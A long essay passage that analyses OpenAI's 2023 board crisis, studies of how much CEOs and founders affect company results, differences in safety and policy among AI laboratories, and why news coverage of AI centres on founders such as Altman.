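The outside investigation supports neither side completely. Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their authority after a breakdown of trust, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. It also found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. WilmerHale was working for a company that had already reinstated Altman, and outsiders can't check the summary against a full report. Still, the finding that trust had broken down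 is close to Toner and McCauley's account.

### Why the board dismissed him

People who accept most of these facts still explain the crisis in four ways. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever blamed a dishonest executive. Nadella blamed a clumsy board, and told the jury that its handling was "amateur city". Many commentators in 2023 saw a conflict between people who feared AI and people who wanted to sell it, and Farrow still gives that conflict some weight. Kak, Myers West and Whittaker saw capital overruling a nonprofit, and Rikap's description of OpenAI as Microsoft's satellite suggests the same. A good explanation has to account for both the dismissal and its reversal.

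Altman's conduct is the best available explanation of why the directors wanted to dismiss him, and all the directors who have testified give it as their reason. But his habits hadn't changed, so they don't explain why the board acted in November 2023. Sutskever had waited for a time when most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. That time came when several directors left in quick succession, for reasons Sutskever couldn't remember.

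OpenAI's structure also let the directors act on their distrust. Loopt's managers had made much the same complaints about Altman, and its investors stood by him. OpenAI's independent directors held no shares in the company, and McCauley said she had joined a body "structured to resist pressure from investors." Directors at an ordinary startup would have had a strong financial reason to overlook the same complaints.

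Inexperience explains how the board dismissed Altman, but not why. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the directors' inexperience. They gave Murati less than a day to prepare, and when she pressed them for a fuller justification, they apparently had none that satisfied her. Nadella also says he never got a specific explanation. But some of the secrecy was deliberate, because the directors' main source believed Altman would talk his way out of trouble if he heard about the plan. The haste that looked amateurish was therefore partly a response to Altman.

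Murati said her issue was "Sam creating chaos", not safety, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. The directors also don't divide neatly into a cautious camp and a commercial one. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticized OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembers it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to inappropriate for a director and at one point told Altman that he supported removing her, but weeks later he joined her in removing Altman.

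Beliefs about AI also mattered because they raised the standard of honesty that the directors expected. Sutskever told colleagues that Altman shouldn't have his "finger on the button", and McCauley testified that the stakes for safety were about to get much higher. Someone who expects a company to build AGI has reason to worry about evasions that would be tolerable in the head of a location-sharing app. On this view, doubting what Altman told them was reason enough for the directors to remove him, even if they agreed with him about how fast to go. This fits both WilmerHale's finding about product safety and the directors' own testimony.

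Capital is the weakest explanation of the dismissal. Three directors without shares and the company's chief scientist removed the man who had raised the money, and the investor that had supplied most of it got less than half an hour's notice. That shouldn't have been possible if whoever has the money makes the rules. A structural writer can point to earlier commercial pressure. Murati's notes from 2022 list a $100 million revenue target as the goal people inside OpenAI cited most, and Altman had told employees that Microsoft wanted to see it met before investing up to $10 billion more. McCauley also came to doubt that the nonprofit was actually supervising the for-profit company. But neither she nor Toner said that she voted against Altman because OpenAI was earning, or trying to earn, too much money.

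### Why the board took him back

Money explains the reversal much better. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff and matching their pay and unvested shares would cost roughly $25 billion. In their letter, staff said that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. Employees would therefore probably protect more of their wealth by moving to Microsoft or getting Altman back than by staying at a shrinking OpenAI under Shear. The offer was believable because Microsoft already had the computers and the rights to OpenAI's technology. In Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, Nadella says he wanted to "hang on to the band" and keep its members from starting a new company or joining Google or xAI.

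The clearest evidence that the pressure did not depend on trust in Altman is that Murati and Sutskever both signed the letter. Murati thought he had deceived her, and Sutskever had written 52 pages against him. Neither said they had changed their mind about his honesty. Murati testified that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", and Sutskever said he wanted to prevent its destruction. Sutskever's shares, which he now values at about $7 billion, may also have influenced him, but he testified that he wasn't worried about losing his equity that weekend.

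The revolt began before Microsoft's public offer of jobs, so Microsoft's money did not start it. Pachocki and several other researchers had left by Friday night, two days before the offer. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote in an email that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had already told Altman and Brockman they would resign. Employees could have worried about the endangered share sale from the start, but the first to quit did so before anyone had promised them another job.

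A more capable board might have survived even with the same money at stake. Sutskever had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way". The directors could have found a permanent successor in advance, reassured Microsoft and told the staff what Altman had done. Instead they asked several hundred people to risk their jobs and savings for a reason they wouldn't explain. It is hard to say whether a good explanation would have held the company together, because the directors' best evidence came from Murati, and she wanted Altman to stay.

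Concern for the mission helps explain why the directors held out as long as they did. When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied, in Sutskever's recollection, that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever disagreed, saying he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right but that these weren't among them.

The directors also considered a merger in which OpenAI's rival Anthropic would take over its leadership. Over the weekend, they discussed it on a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one colleague. Sutskever did not know which side had proposed the merger. He remembered Anthropic's leaders as excited, the other directors as much more supportive than he was, and Toner as the most supportive of all. The talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles that he could not name. A merger would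 have removed a competitor from the race, which increases safety in most of the mathematical models. But the employees who were ready to follow Altman to Microsoft might have done so, leaving the Amodeis with a company that had lost most of its staff.

The negotiations over the new board show both the extent and the limits of Microsoft's power. Scott answered the suggestion of Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, with "Strong strong no". Her name appears in an unredacted version of the messages, described in GeekWire's report on Nadella's testimony. Nadella admitted that he had objected to her and to a former Amazon director because of their ties to competitors. He said the board was free to ignore him and that Altman had started the discussion. None of the people Nadella suggested had a background in safety, and when Musk's lawyer asked why, he replied that he didn't think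 safety was the problem.

But Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Its president, Brad Smith, warned that appointing Summers was "too risky" because Altman's future would depend on him, but Summers joined the board anyway. Microsoft received a nonvoting observer's seat. A legal complaint reproduced by HackerNoon alleges that Altman "handpicked" the new directors, but the messages suggest something closer to a compromise. Altman accepted an investigation, a board without himself on it and a director who had just voted to dismiss him.

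### Altman's part in his own return

Character roughly explains Altman's dismissal, and money and staff shares roughly explain its reversal. The two explanations overlap, though, because Altman had spent years creating the conditions that led to his return.

Sam Altman negotiated OpenAI's first agreement with Microsoft in 2016, for $50 million of donated computing. In early 2021, during talks about another investment, he told Microsoft's executives that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". He had recruited researchers by presenting himself as someone who shared their fears about AI. After the board dismissed him, he argued to investors that it had done so for vague reasons. Farrow and Marantz think that he works out what people want and tells them he wants it too. If they are right, this habit lost him the directors' trust but had also won him much of the support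 that brought him back, so a founder-centered writer can explain both his dismissal and his return by a single trait.

Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI make Altman look more replaceable. In 2018 its executives saw little reason to give OpenAI more computing power. They changed their minds in 2019, after Scott studied how far Microsoft had fallen behind Google and became "very, very worried". Because Microsoft needed a laboratory and OpenAI needed computers, another chief executive could have made a similar deal. Microsoft had invested $13 billion, so Nadella would have tried to protect OpenAI whoever was running it. He denies demanding Altman's return and says he wanted stability.

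Employees' shares and Microsoft's investment gave people something to lose, but they don't explain why stability required Altman in particular. Murati and Shear each served as interim chief executive during the crisis, and Microsoft could have backed either of them. It backed Altman because the staff would follow him and might otherwise leave for competitors. He was so hard to replace because people believed that only he could preserve what they stood to lose. A chief executive with the same investor and employee shares, but without that following, might not have been reinstated.

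The directors still had a choice on Tuesday night. No contract or law required them to take Altman back, and Toner at least had been prepared to see the company fail. Altman later said, on a podcast that California Insider quotes, that the board could legally fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure. In court he added that the old board had technically dismissed him, rehired him and appointed its own successors. That is accurate, but it omits that nearly the entire staff had threatened to leave.

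The crisis is better evidence about who controlled OpenAI than about racing. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety there, testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience and that the company later dissolved the two teams working on the long-term risks of AGI. She had also watched OpenAI shift from research toward products over several years, so a new CEO who inherited its investors and costs might have continued that shift. Shear had publicly favored slowing AI development before he became CEO, but he held the job for about two days.

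## How much difference does one leader make?

Shear's two days at OpenAI were too short to show what a more cautious chief executive would have done with the company. Researchers who study leadership look for longer comparisons. They examine how much results change when the leader changes and conditions stay roughly the same, and they consider a leader replaceable if the results change little.

A leader can be replaceable in one respect and not in another. A new chief executive might buy as much compute as the last one but refuse to work for the military. Most of the research is about profits and economic growth, because companies and governments publish those figures every year.

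### Dividing the credit for profits

The usual method for companies is variance decomposition. It splits the differences in performance across many companies and years into shares that go with the industry, the company, the calendar year and the chief executive. Suppose that two companies in the same industry each have two chief executives in four years, and earn these returns on their assets:

| Company | Chief executive | First year in the job | Second year in the job | Average |
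|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ana (years 1–2) | 10% | 8% | 9% |
| A | Ben (years 3–4) | 8% | 6% | 7% |
| B | Cleo (years 1–2) | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| B | Dan (years 3–4) | 4% | 6% | 5% |

The eight results average 6 percent, and their squared distances from that average add up to 48. Company A averages 8 percent and company B 4 percent. If every result had matched its company's average, the total would have been 32, so the company accounts for 32/48, or 67 percent. Each chief executive's average is one point above or below the company's, which accounts for another 8, or 17 percent. The last 8 comes from unexplained ups and downs within each person's time in office. Industry accounts for none of the total because both companies are in the same industry, and neither does the calendar year, because the two companies together average 6 percent every year.

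The result depends heavily on the order of these steps. If the calculation had started with the chief executives, they would have been credited with 83 percent, because Ana's average already reflects the advantages of working at company A. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, show the same problem in real data. Chief executives account for 18 percent of the differences in returns when they come last and 53 percent when they come first. Researchers usually put them last, which credits circumstances with whatever could be explained by either.

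The method also can't separate a chief executive's effect from the company's when the company has had only one, so researchers often drop such companies. That rule would exclude Anthropic, which Amodei has led since its founding.

Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor pioneered this kind of study in 1972, with 20 years of data from 13 industries. Their article became the standard citation for the view that leaders make little difference, but Thomas (1988) argued that it and later studies like it had consistently shown the opposite. Lieberson and O'Connor also found that chief executives mattered more in fast-growing industries than in slow-growing ones, which is especially relevant to AI.

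The longest run of data comes from Quigley and Hambrick (2015), in *Has the “CEO Effect” Increased in Recent Decades?*, who followed 1,015 American companies and 2,732 chief executives over 60 years. They divided the differences in return on assets like this:

| Share that goes with | 1950–1969 | 1970–1989 | 1990–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 5.4% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Industry | 16.1% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
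| Company | 47.9% | 34.7% | 31.8% |
| Chief executive | 7.8% | 10.8% | 15.7% |
| Unexplained | 22.9% | 46.4% | 46.7% |

The chief executive's share doubled, though the company's share was still twice as large. The unexplained share also doubled, which is a problem for the method because a chief executive can easily get credit for something unexplained.

### How much of it is luck?

In *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, Fitza (2014) tested how much of the variation in company returns this method attributes to chief executives by chance. Fitza kept a real list of companies and chief executives but replaced every return with a random number. The method still attributed 13.3 percent of the variation to chief executives on average, compared with 17.7 percent for the real returns. Fitza concluded that only 3.9 to 5.0 percent was clearly distinguishable from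 chance.

Random numbers produce an apparent chief executive effect because most chief executives serve for only a few years, and averages of a few random numbers differ. The size of the effect can be predicted from the numbers of chief executives, companies and annual results. When Quigley and Graffin repeated the test, they had 20,348 annual results from 1,399 companies with 3,627 chief executives. There were 2,228 more chief executives than companies, equal to 11 percent of the number of annual results, and the effect they found with random numbers was also 11 percent.

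Quigley and Graffin replied that Fitza had subtracted too much for chance. Random data are all noise, but real profits also reflect lasting differences between companies and industries, so less noise can be mistaken for the effect of chief executives. With a standard correction for the number of chief executives, they attributed 13 percent of the variation in profits to chief executives in the real data and zero in the random data. A multilevel model, which groups chief executives within companies and companies within industries, gave 21.8 percent and 0.1 percent.

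Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, answered that under more realistic assumptions about chance the effect almost disappears, whichever method researchers use. The random numbers in the first test were independent from year to year, but real luck can last for most of a chief executive's time in office. Mary Barra, for example, inherited a recall over faulty ignition switches at General Motors. Quigley and Graffin had conceded this possibility but expected good and bad luck to cancel out. Luck does cancel out in an average, but variance decomposition measures how far apart chief executives are, and lasting luck pushes them further apart. Fitza is right that this kind of luck matters, although it is hard to say how much of the 21.8 percent it explains.

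The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because these percentages are shares of variance, which is based on squared distances from the average. Returns in Quigley and Graffin's sample averaged 4.6 percent, with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of 7.6 points. If chief executives account for 4 percent of the variance, one who is a standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 points to the company's return. If they account for 21.8 percent, that executive adds about 3.6 points. Even the smaller effect would be worth a lot of money to shareholders, though other causes explain most of the differences in returns under either estimate.

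### Leaders who died in office

Comparing one leader with the next can also mislead because boards and voters often remove leaders when things are going badly, so a later recovery may have little to do with the successor. Economists avoid this problem by studying leaders' deaths, because a heart attack or a plane crash rarely has anything to do with how the company or country was doing.

In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Jones and Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. They compared each country's economic growth in the five years before the death with its growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. On average, growth did not change, but in individual countries it rose or fell more than usual, and the variance of these changes was 31 percent higher than normal. Jones and Olken calculate that a leader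 one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if the deaths had happened five or six years earlier, and the effect disappeared.

The effect came from autocrats, for whom the estimate was 2.1 points. It was strongest where there were no political parties or legislature to restrain them. Jones and Olken found no detectable effect in democracies, though they studied too few democratic leaders to rule out a modest one.

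By analogy with autocrats, a founder whose shares outvote everyone else's should have more effect on a company than a chief executive whose board can dismiss him. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta is the clearest case. The analogy is limited because Zuckerberg, unlike most autocrats, has competitors who can take his customers within months.

Jones and Olken also point out that their test would find no effect if each leader resembled the one before, however powerful they all were. This matters for the structural account of AI. If investors and boards always choose people who want to move fast, replacing one with another will change little, but that doesn't prove a different kind of person would have been powerless.

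### Founders at the start and ten years on

In *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (2015), the economists Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide applied the same idea to new companies. Of the 16,127 Norwegian firms they studied, 205 had lost a founder who owned most of the shares. They matched each of these with a similar firm that had started in the same year and whose founder was still alive. A founder's death cut the firm's chance of survival by about 25 percent and doubled its chance of bankruptcy. Sales hadn't recovered four or five years later.

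The final version, *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), covers nearly 1,500 deaths, partly because it counts anyone who started with at least 10 percent of the shares. Among the larger startups, sales fell by about 60 percent on average. The death of a founder who managed the firm did much more damage than the death of a hired manager, so the disruption of losing a boss can't fully explain the damage.

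Even the larger startups in this sample were tiny compared with OpenAI, and most Norwegian firms have no deputy ready to take over. Other studies suggest that founders of bigger companies are easier to replace. *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2018) looked at American startups with venture capital. Those that replaced a founder did worse than others, probably because investors step in when a startup is struggling. To correct for this, Ewens and Marx used changes in 14 states' laws on non-compete agreements, which affected how easily a startup could hire an outside executive. They then found that replacing founders improved performance. Becker and Hvide also cite an older study of 53 senior executives' deaths at listed American companies, in which share prices tended to rise when a founding chief executive died. Investors may have thought that some founders had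 stayed too long.

A firm's age seems to matter too. In their working paper, Becker and Hvide found large effects for firms up to seven years old and weaker ones for older firms. The decline may be gradual, because Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, an account of the paper's final version, describes a major setback even for firms more than eight years old.

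Founders plausibly matter most at the beginning. Becker and Hvide give the example of a restaurant, whose founder chooses the location, menu and staff, and may be dispensable afterward. They also cite research on 156 fast-growing companies that eventually went public. Almost none changed their line of business along the way, although their managers changed often. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic likewise chose a goal, a legal structure and a first group of researchers. A successor today would inherit those choices along with the company's contracts, and so would have less to decide.

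Founders share some of their influence with the people they hire first. In *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023) studied the premature deaths of workers at American startups. Losing an employee who had joined in the first year shrank a startup about as much as losing a founder, and the effect lasted at least ten years. These early employees became relatively more important as the company aged. Amodei joined OpenAI within a year of its founding, so losing him may have changed the company as much as losing a founder would have.

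### What profits leave out

None of these studies measures how much danger a leader was willing to accept. A company that skips safety tests and suffers no consequences can earn as much profit as one that runs them, or more. If a chief executive doubled the chance of a disaster, the company's accounts would look normal until the disaster happened.

Some of the research comes closer to the decisions that matter in a race. Bennedsen, Pérez‐González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, studied what happened at Danish companies when the chief executive went to the hospital. Both investment and profit changed, and the effects were larger in growing companies and in industries that depend on skilled people, both of which describe AI laboratories. But how much a company invests is weak evidence of how carefully it tests what it builds. Jones and Olken looked at one kind of danger, war, and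 found no unusual change after a leader's death, but wars are so rare that their test could easily have missed one. AI catastrophes would be even harder to study this way.

Variance decomposition also doesn't capture the effect of leaders who change a whole industry. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, most of its competitors sped up. In a study of AI companies, a change that affected all of them in the same year would count as an effect of the year rather than of Altman.

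A better way to judge how replaceable AI leaders are is to compare what the laboratories did. There are too few laboratories for statistical analysis, and they differ in much more than their leaders, but the comparison is at least about the relevant kind of conduct.

### What different leaders did alike

All the leading laboratories bet on scale. Altman and Amodei did so out of conviction. Hassabis was "deeply skeptical" of it, according to VandeHei, who writes that Hassabis had expected scientists and world leaders to govern AI's development and show it to the public only after solving the big problems. Yet his employer, Google, is one of the biggest spenders on data centers. When a skeptic and two believers end up doing the same thing, their beliefs probably aren't the main reason. However, Hassabis may have had to follow only because the other two had shown that scale worked.

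All four also turned to outside money. Hassabis went to Google, Altman and Amodei went to cloud companies and other investors, and Musk had gone to the public by August 2026 through a sale of SpaceX shares.

Commercial pressure has also made their products more alike. The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*, an interview with its AI reporter Hayden Field, describes how OpenAI promised in 2026 to give up its "side quests" and focus on programming tools and business customers, where Anthropic was making its money. Then advisers warned OpenAI that investors wouldn't want a lagging copy of Anthropic, so it kept its consumer products and hardware plans, again reacting to a competitor.

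### Where they differed

Companies differ most clearly in the terms on which they release and sell their models. Anthropic held back its first chatbot in 2022, while OpenAI hurried to release one. In July 2025, xAI launched Grok 4 without the safety report that its rivals usually publish. But that spring OpenAI had also released GPT-4.1 without one, and Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro only weeks after making the model available.

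Safety spending is hard to compare because companies don't share a definition of it, and research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, graded companies on their wider safety practices, giving Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and both xAI and Meta a D. The grades are one campaigning organization's judgment, but they suggest that leaders have some freedom over safety and that none had used it to do very well.

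OpenAI's and Anthropic's leaders have made different political choices. Anthropic endorsed California's AI safety bill, SB 53, in September 2025, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favor regulating AI. The Verge reports that OpenAI wants a voluntary framework and that its president, Brockman, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Donald Trump. Altman said the donation was personal. The two companies face similar costs and competitors, so their leaders' views probably explain some of the difference. Business strategy may also explain some of it, since a reputation for caution helps Anthropic sell to large companies.

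In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In February 2026, Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Within hours, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, which Altman said contained similar limits. A chief executive who cared only about revenue probably wouldn't have taken that risk. But Amodei's refusal didn't keep AI out of the Pentagon's classified systems, because OpenAI was ready to supply it.

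Hassabis's record on the same subject favors the structural account. When he sold DeepMind in 2014, he insisted that Google not use its technology for military purposes. In February 2025, Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons. Hassabis and another executive signed the announcement, and they justified the change by pointing to global competition for leadership in AI. He may have sincerely changed his mind, but his position changed along with his company's circumstances.

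### Changes of leadership in 2026

A change of leader at a laboratory comes closer to the comparison researchers want, because the company stays the same. OpenAI went through a partial change of this kind in 2026. PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026) reported that Brockman took over the ChatGPT business in July after Simo left. By August he was running the company's daily operations, according to The Verge, while Altman focused on long-term direction and the planned share sale. That month Brockman also told Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, that she would be leaving after eight months at the company.

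Much of OpenAI's strategy stayed the same under Brockman. Simo had written the internal memo about giving up side quests, so he inherited that decision. He also inherited a shortage of compute, which had caused arguments between the research and product teams under every previous executive. A move toward cybersecurity may reflect his own influence, since the headline of The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* attributes it to him. But in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, Lovely (2026) used internal messages to show that OpenAI's staff could still overrule him.

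OpenAI's consolidation under Brockman is a weak test of whether a leader can be replaced, mainly because Altman is still chief executive and Brockman is a co-founder who quit in protest when the board dismissed Altman. "I'm constant, Sam is a constant," Brockman told CNBC in defense of the turnover. In OpenAI's early years, Brockman did question Altman's motives for wanting to be chief executive, so the two aren't interchangeable. But if OpenAI carries on much as before, its circumstances may leave no alternative, or the reason could be that two like-minded founders remain in charge. If it changes, the cause could be the share sale that the company is planning for 2027, according to Parekh's *OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO* (2026).

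The change at DeepMind is a slightly better test, because Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations from Hassabis himself. But he did so when the laboratory's next flagship model was months late. If DeepMind now releases models faster, he may deserve the credit, or Google may have been determined to speed up releases no matter who was in charge. Ewens and Marx faced the same problem when they studied startups that replaced their founders, and they needed changes in the law across 14 states to resolve it.

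## Why does coverage of AI center on founders?

Research on leadership suggests that a company's circumstances usually explain more of its results than its chief executive does, but chief executives still feature heavily in news about AI. Some founders have enough power to deserve the attention, but the way journalists find and sell stories would favor founders even if they had much less power.

### What reporters can find out

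A reporter who wants to know why a company released a model in a particular week can ask the people who were in the room, then compare their accounts of the argument and of what the chief executive said.

Companies know this access is valuable. *The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025), a review of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, reports that OpenAI refused to speak to Hao for three years after she wrote the first major profile of the company in 2019. OpenAI also invited her to interview employees at its headquarters, then withdrew the invitation. In 2025 Altman posted that OpenAI had participated in only two of the forthcoming books about the company and himself, those by Keach Hagey and Ashlee Vance. Hao told Mashable that the company had promised for months to cooperate with her too, but never did. Reporters can still write about a company's leader after losing access to the company. Hao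 interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI executives and employees.

Lawsuits between founders also help, because they make private messages public, as Musk's case against OpenAI did. Records about water and labor are harder to get. Daniel Pena, a scholar in Montevideo, had to sue Uruguay's environment ministry to learn how much water a proposed Google data center could use. Hao also told Scientific American about Winnie, who helped train AI models through a platform called Remotasks and never knew which company she was working for. A reporter who wants to connect Winnie's work to a frontier developer therefore needs another source.

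Conflict makes a story easier to tell. OpenAI's board crisis had two sides, a reversal and an ending within five days, while a data center contract runs for years and seldom changes from week to week. Hao twice describes company retreats at which Sutskever burned a wooden effigy representing a deceitful superintelligence. A reporter covering a loan agreement has no comparable scene to describe. A supply chain also lacks a main character, because nobody is present at every stage, from mines and power stations through chip factories and data centers to the people who label text.

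Writers can still include people in a structural account of the AI industry. Hao introduces a refugee in Colombia, a content moderator in Kenya, and activists in Chile and Uruguay. So the need for characters explains why journalists write about individuals, but not why they choose founders so often. Founders' fame probably matters more. Readers already know who Altman is, whereas Hao traveled to five continents for her reporting and then had to explain who each of her other characters was.

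Hernandes and Corsi (2024) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* that specialist reporters are expensive and that newsrooms have been shrinking. Editors therefore give technical subjects to generalists, who have little time and rely on material from public relations agencies. Much of that material announces products, so tight budgets may produce more stories about new chatbots than about the founders whose companies make them.

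### What content analyses have counted

None of the main studies of AI coverage measures what share of stories center on founders. Researchers have counted sources, topics and names, which gives only a rough idea of that share.

*An Industry-Led Debate*, an early and much-cited 2018 study by Brennen and Nielsen, examined eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets. According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60 percent of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives from industry. A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government. Twelve percent of the articles mentioned Elon Musk, five years before he started xAI. Executives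 were therefore already prominent in AI coverage before ChatGPT, but mainly as people selling products.

Coverage of AI grew enormously after ChatGPT came out. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, from the six months before the launch and the six months after. They used software to label the kind of situation that each sentence about AI described. Linguists also call these situations frames, but they are much narrower than Entman's. A word like "CEO" signals a "Leadership" frame, which has one role for the leader and another for what they lead.

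Leadership frames and statements by speakers both made up a larger share of the total after the launch. Ryazanov and colleagues illustrate leadership frames with a sentence that describes Altman as "emerging as the tech titan of the AI age". But the leadership category also includes presidents and lawmakers, so the increase doesn't show that founders in particular became more prominent.

The Brazilian study comes closer. Hernandes and Corsi sorted 3,560 articles from 13 news outlets, published between July 2023 and February 2024, into topics:

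| Topic | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI at work | 1,089 | 31% |
| New products and how to use them | 632 | 18% |
| Fake images and other misuse | 524 | 15% |
| Finance, especially share prices | 342 | 10% |
| Elections and regulation | 290 | 8% |
| Altman's dismissal and return | 143 | 4% |

Even though the board crisis fell within those eight months, stories about Nvidia and the stock market outnumbered stories about Altman by more than two to one. The four days with exceptionally heavy coverage followed the Brazilian launch of Google's chatbot, a jump in Nvidia's market value and new election rules from Brazil's electoral court, not the crisis.

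Altman is more prominent in a count of names. His name appeared 1,070 times, slightly more often than Nvidia's and much more often than Meta's, while Musk's appeared 798 times. This suggests that Altman often turned up in stories about something else. *Dream machine* (2026), a study of AI and the creative economy, found him in 32 of its articles, more than any other public figure and just ahead of Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated performer, with 30. Hassabis appeared in four. Neither Musk nor Amodei was on its list of people who appeared in at least three, so a founder's prominence depends a great deal on the subject.

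Counting how often articles name founders is a poor way to measure founder focus, because a reporter can quote or even profile Altman without treating him as the cause of events. To measure it properly, researchers would have to read each article and record how the reporter explains what happened.

The choice of reporters may also matter. Ryazanov and colleagues cite an earlier study of 3,098 articles that four British and American outlets published over 11 years. One journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of them. He also wrote the book *Genius Makers*. A reporter who covers the same few companies for that long gets to know the people who run them, and those contacts are likely to influence which stories he hears first.

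### How companies put their leaders forward

In April 2026, OpenAI went further than inviting friendly reporters and bought TBPN (Technology Business Programming Network), a daily livestreamed talk show about technology and business. Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026) describes its fans as few but influential. PPC Land puts the price in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and attributes the show's growth to access, friendliness and a "deliberate avoidance of adversarial journalism".

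The show had a daily audience of about 70,000, according to a Variety figure quoted in Reformed Journal's *The rules don't apply. We're not a typical company*. Even at $100 million, OpenAI would have paid more than $1,400 per viewer, which makes sense only if it cared who those viewers were. Fidji Simo, then one of OpenAI's top executives, praised the show's ability to bring together influential people in technology, business and culture in the announcement of the deal (OpenAI, 2026). She also told staff that "the standard communications playbook just doesn't apply to us".

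OpenAI promised that TBPN, the tech talk show it acquired, would keep its editorial independence. Altman called it his favorite tech show and wrote, "I don't expect them to go any easier on us", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026). But the show reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Tech Talk Show TBPN in Rare Move Into Media* (2026). This arrangement is bad for independence because Lehane's job is to advance OpenAI's interests with governments and the public. The promise will also be hard to test, because a show that seldom asked founders hostile questions before the sale could continue unchanged and still be useful to its owner.

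Other founders also have ways to reach the public. Musk has owned a far larger outlet since he bought Twitter, now X, in 2022. Amodei writes long essays, such as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), about the good that powerful AI could do. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) analyzed 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. Their views varied widely, and became more polarized and on the whole more favorable to technology after ChatGPT's release. The most common story combined promises of a wonderful future with claims that progress is inevitable. Executives also tended to admit a risk just before proposing more technology as the remedy. Pérez-Urbina treats the results of his own scoring system as a rough guide, but the claim of inevitability is easy to find in the leaders' own words.

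In a September 2024 essay, Altman wrote that OpenAI succeeded because deep learning "got predictably better with scale" and the company kept putting more resources into it. In a 2023 New York Times profile by Metz, he paraphrased J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, as saying that technology happens because it is possible. He also pointed out that he and Oppenheimer share a birthday.

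Like Amodei's comparison of himself to Szilard, this comparison makes a founder a historic hero while implying that somebody else would have built the technology without him, so it brings him attention without much blame. A reporter who prints it uncritically writes a story that looks founder-centered but doesn't hold any founder responsible.

### The argument of *Empire of AI*

Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) shows how hard it is to avoid putting founders at the center, because she set out to write about something larger. Early on, she writes that "this is not a corporate book". She also calls it "a prism through which to see far beyond" OpenAI and "a meditation on power", as quoted in Position Papers' *Asking important questions about AI*. She conducted over 300 interviews with around 260 people, according to C-VILLE Weekly's *Karen Hao's new book explores the impact of artificial intelligence*.

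Karen Hao argues that AI companies work like colonial empires. In the prologue to her book, published separately as *An Excerpt from Empire of AI*, she writes that empires seized resources that weren't theirs, exploited the people they ruled and justified both by pointing to progress and to rival empires. She says AI companies take writers' and artists' work, personal data, land, energy and water, pay people very little to clean up the data, and point to competitors to excuse moving so fast. Elsewhere in the book, she writes that the companies also monopolize knowledge by hiring most of the leading researchers. She concedes that they don't use the open violence of the old empires.

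This argument is persuasive largely because of the reporting from Kenya. Mophat Okinyi worked in Nairobi for Sama, a contractor that OpenAI hired in 2021 to help build a filter against toxic text. His team read sexual material, much of it produced by AI, including descriptions of child abuse. He had to review 15,000 pieces a month for less than $13 a day, and he became depressed. The filter made it possible to sell OpenAI's models to the public, so the race depended partly on his work, but he had no say in the race.

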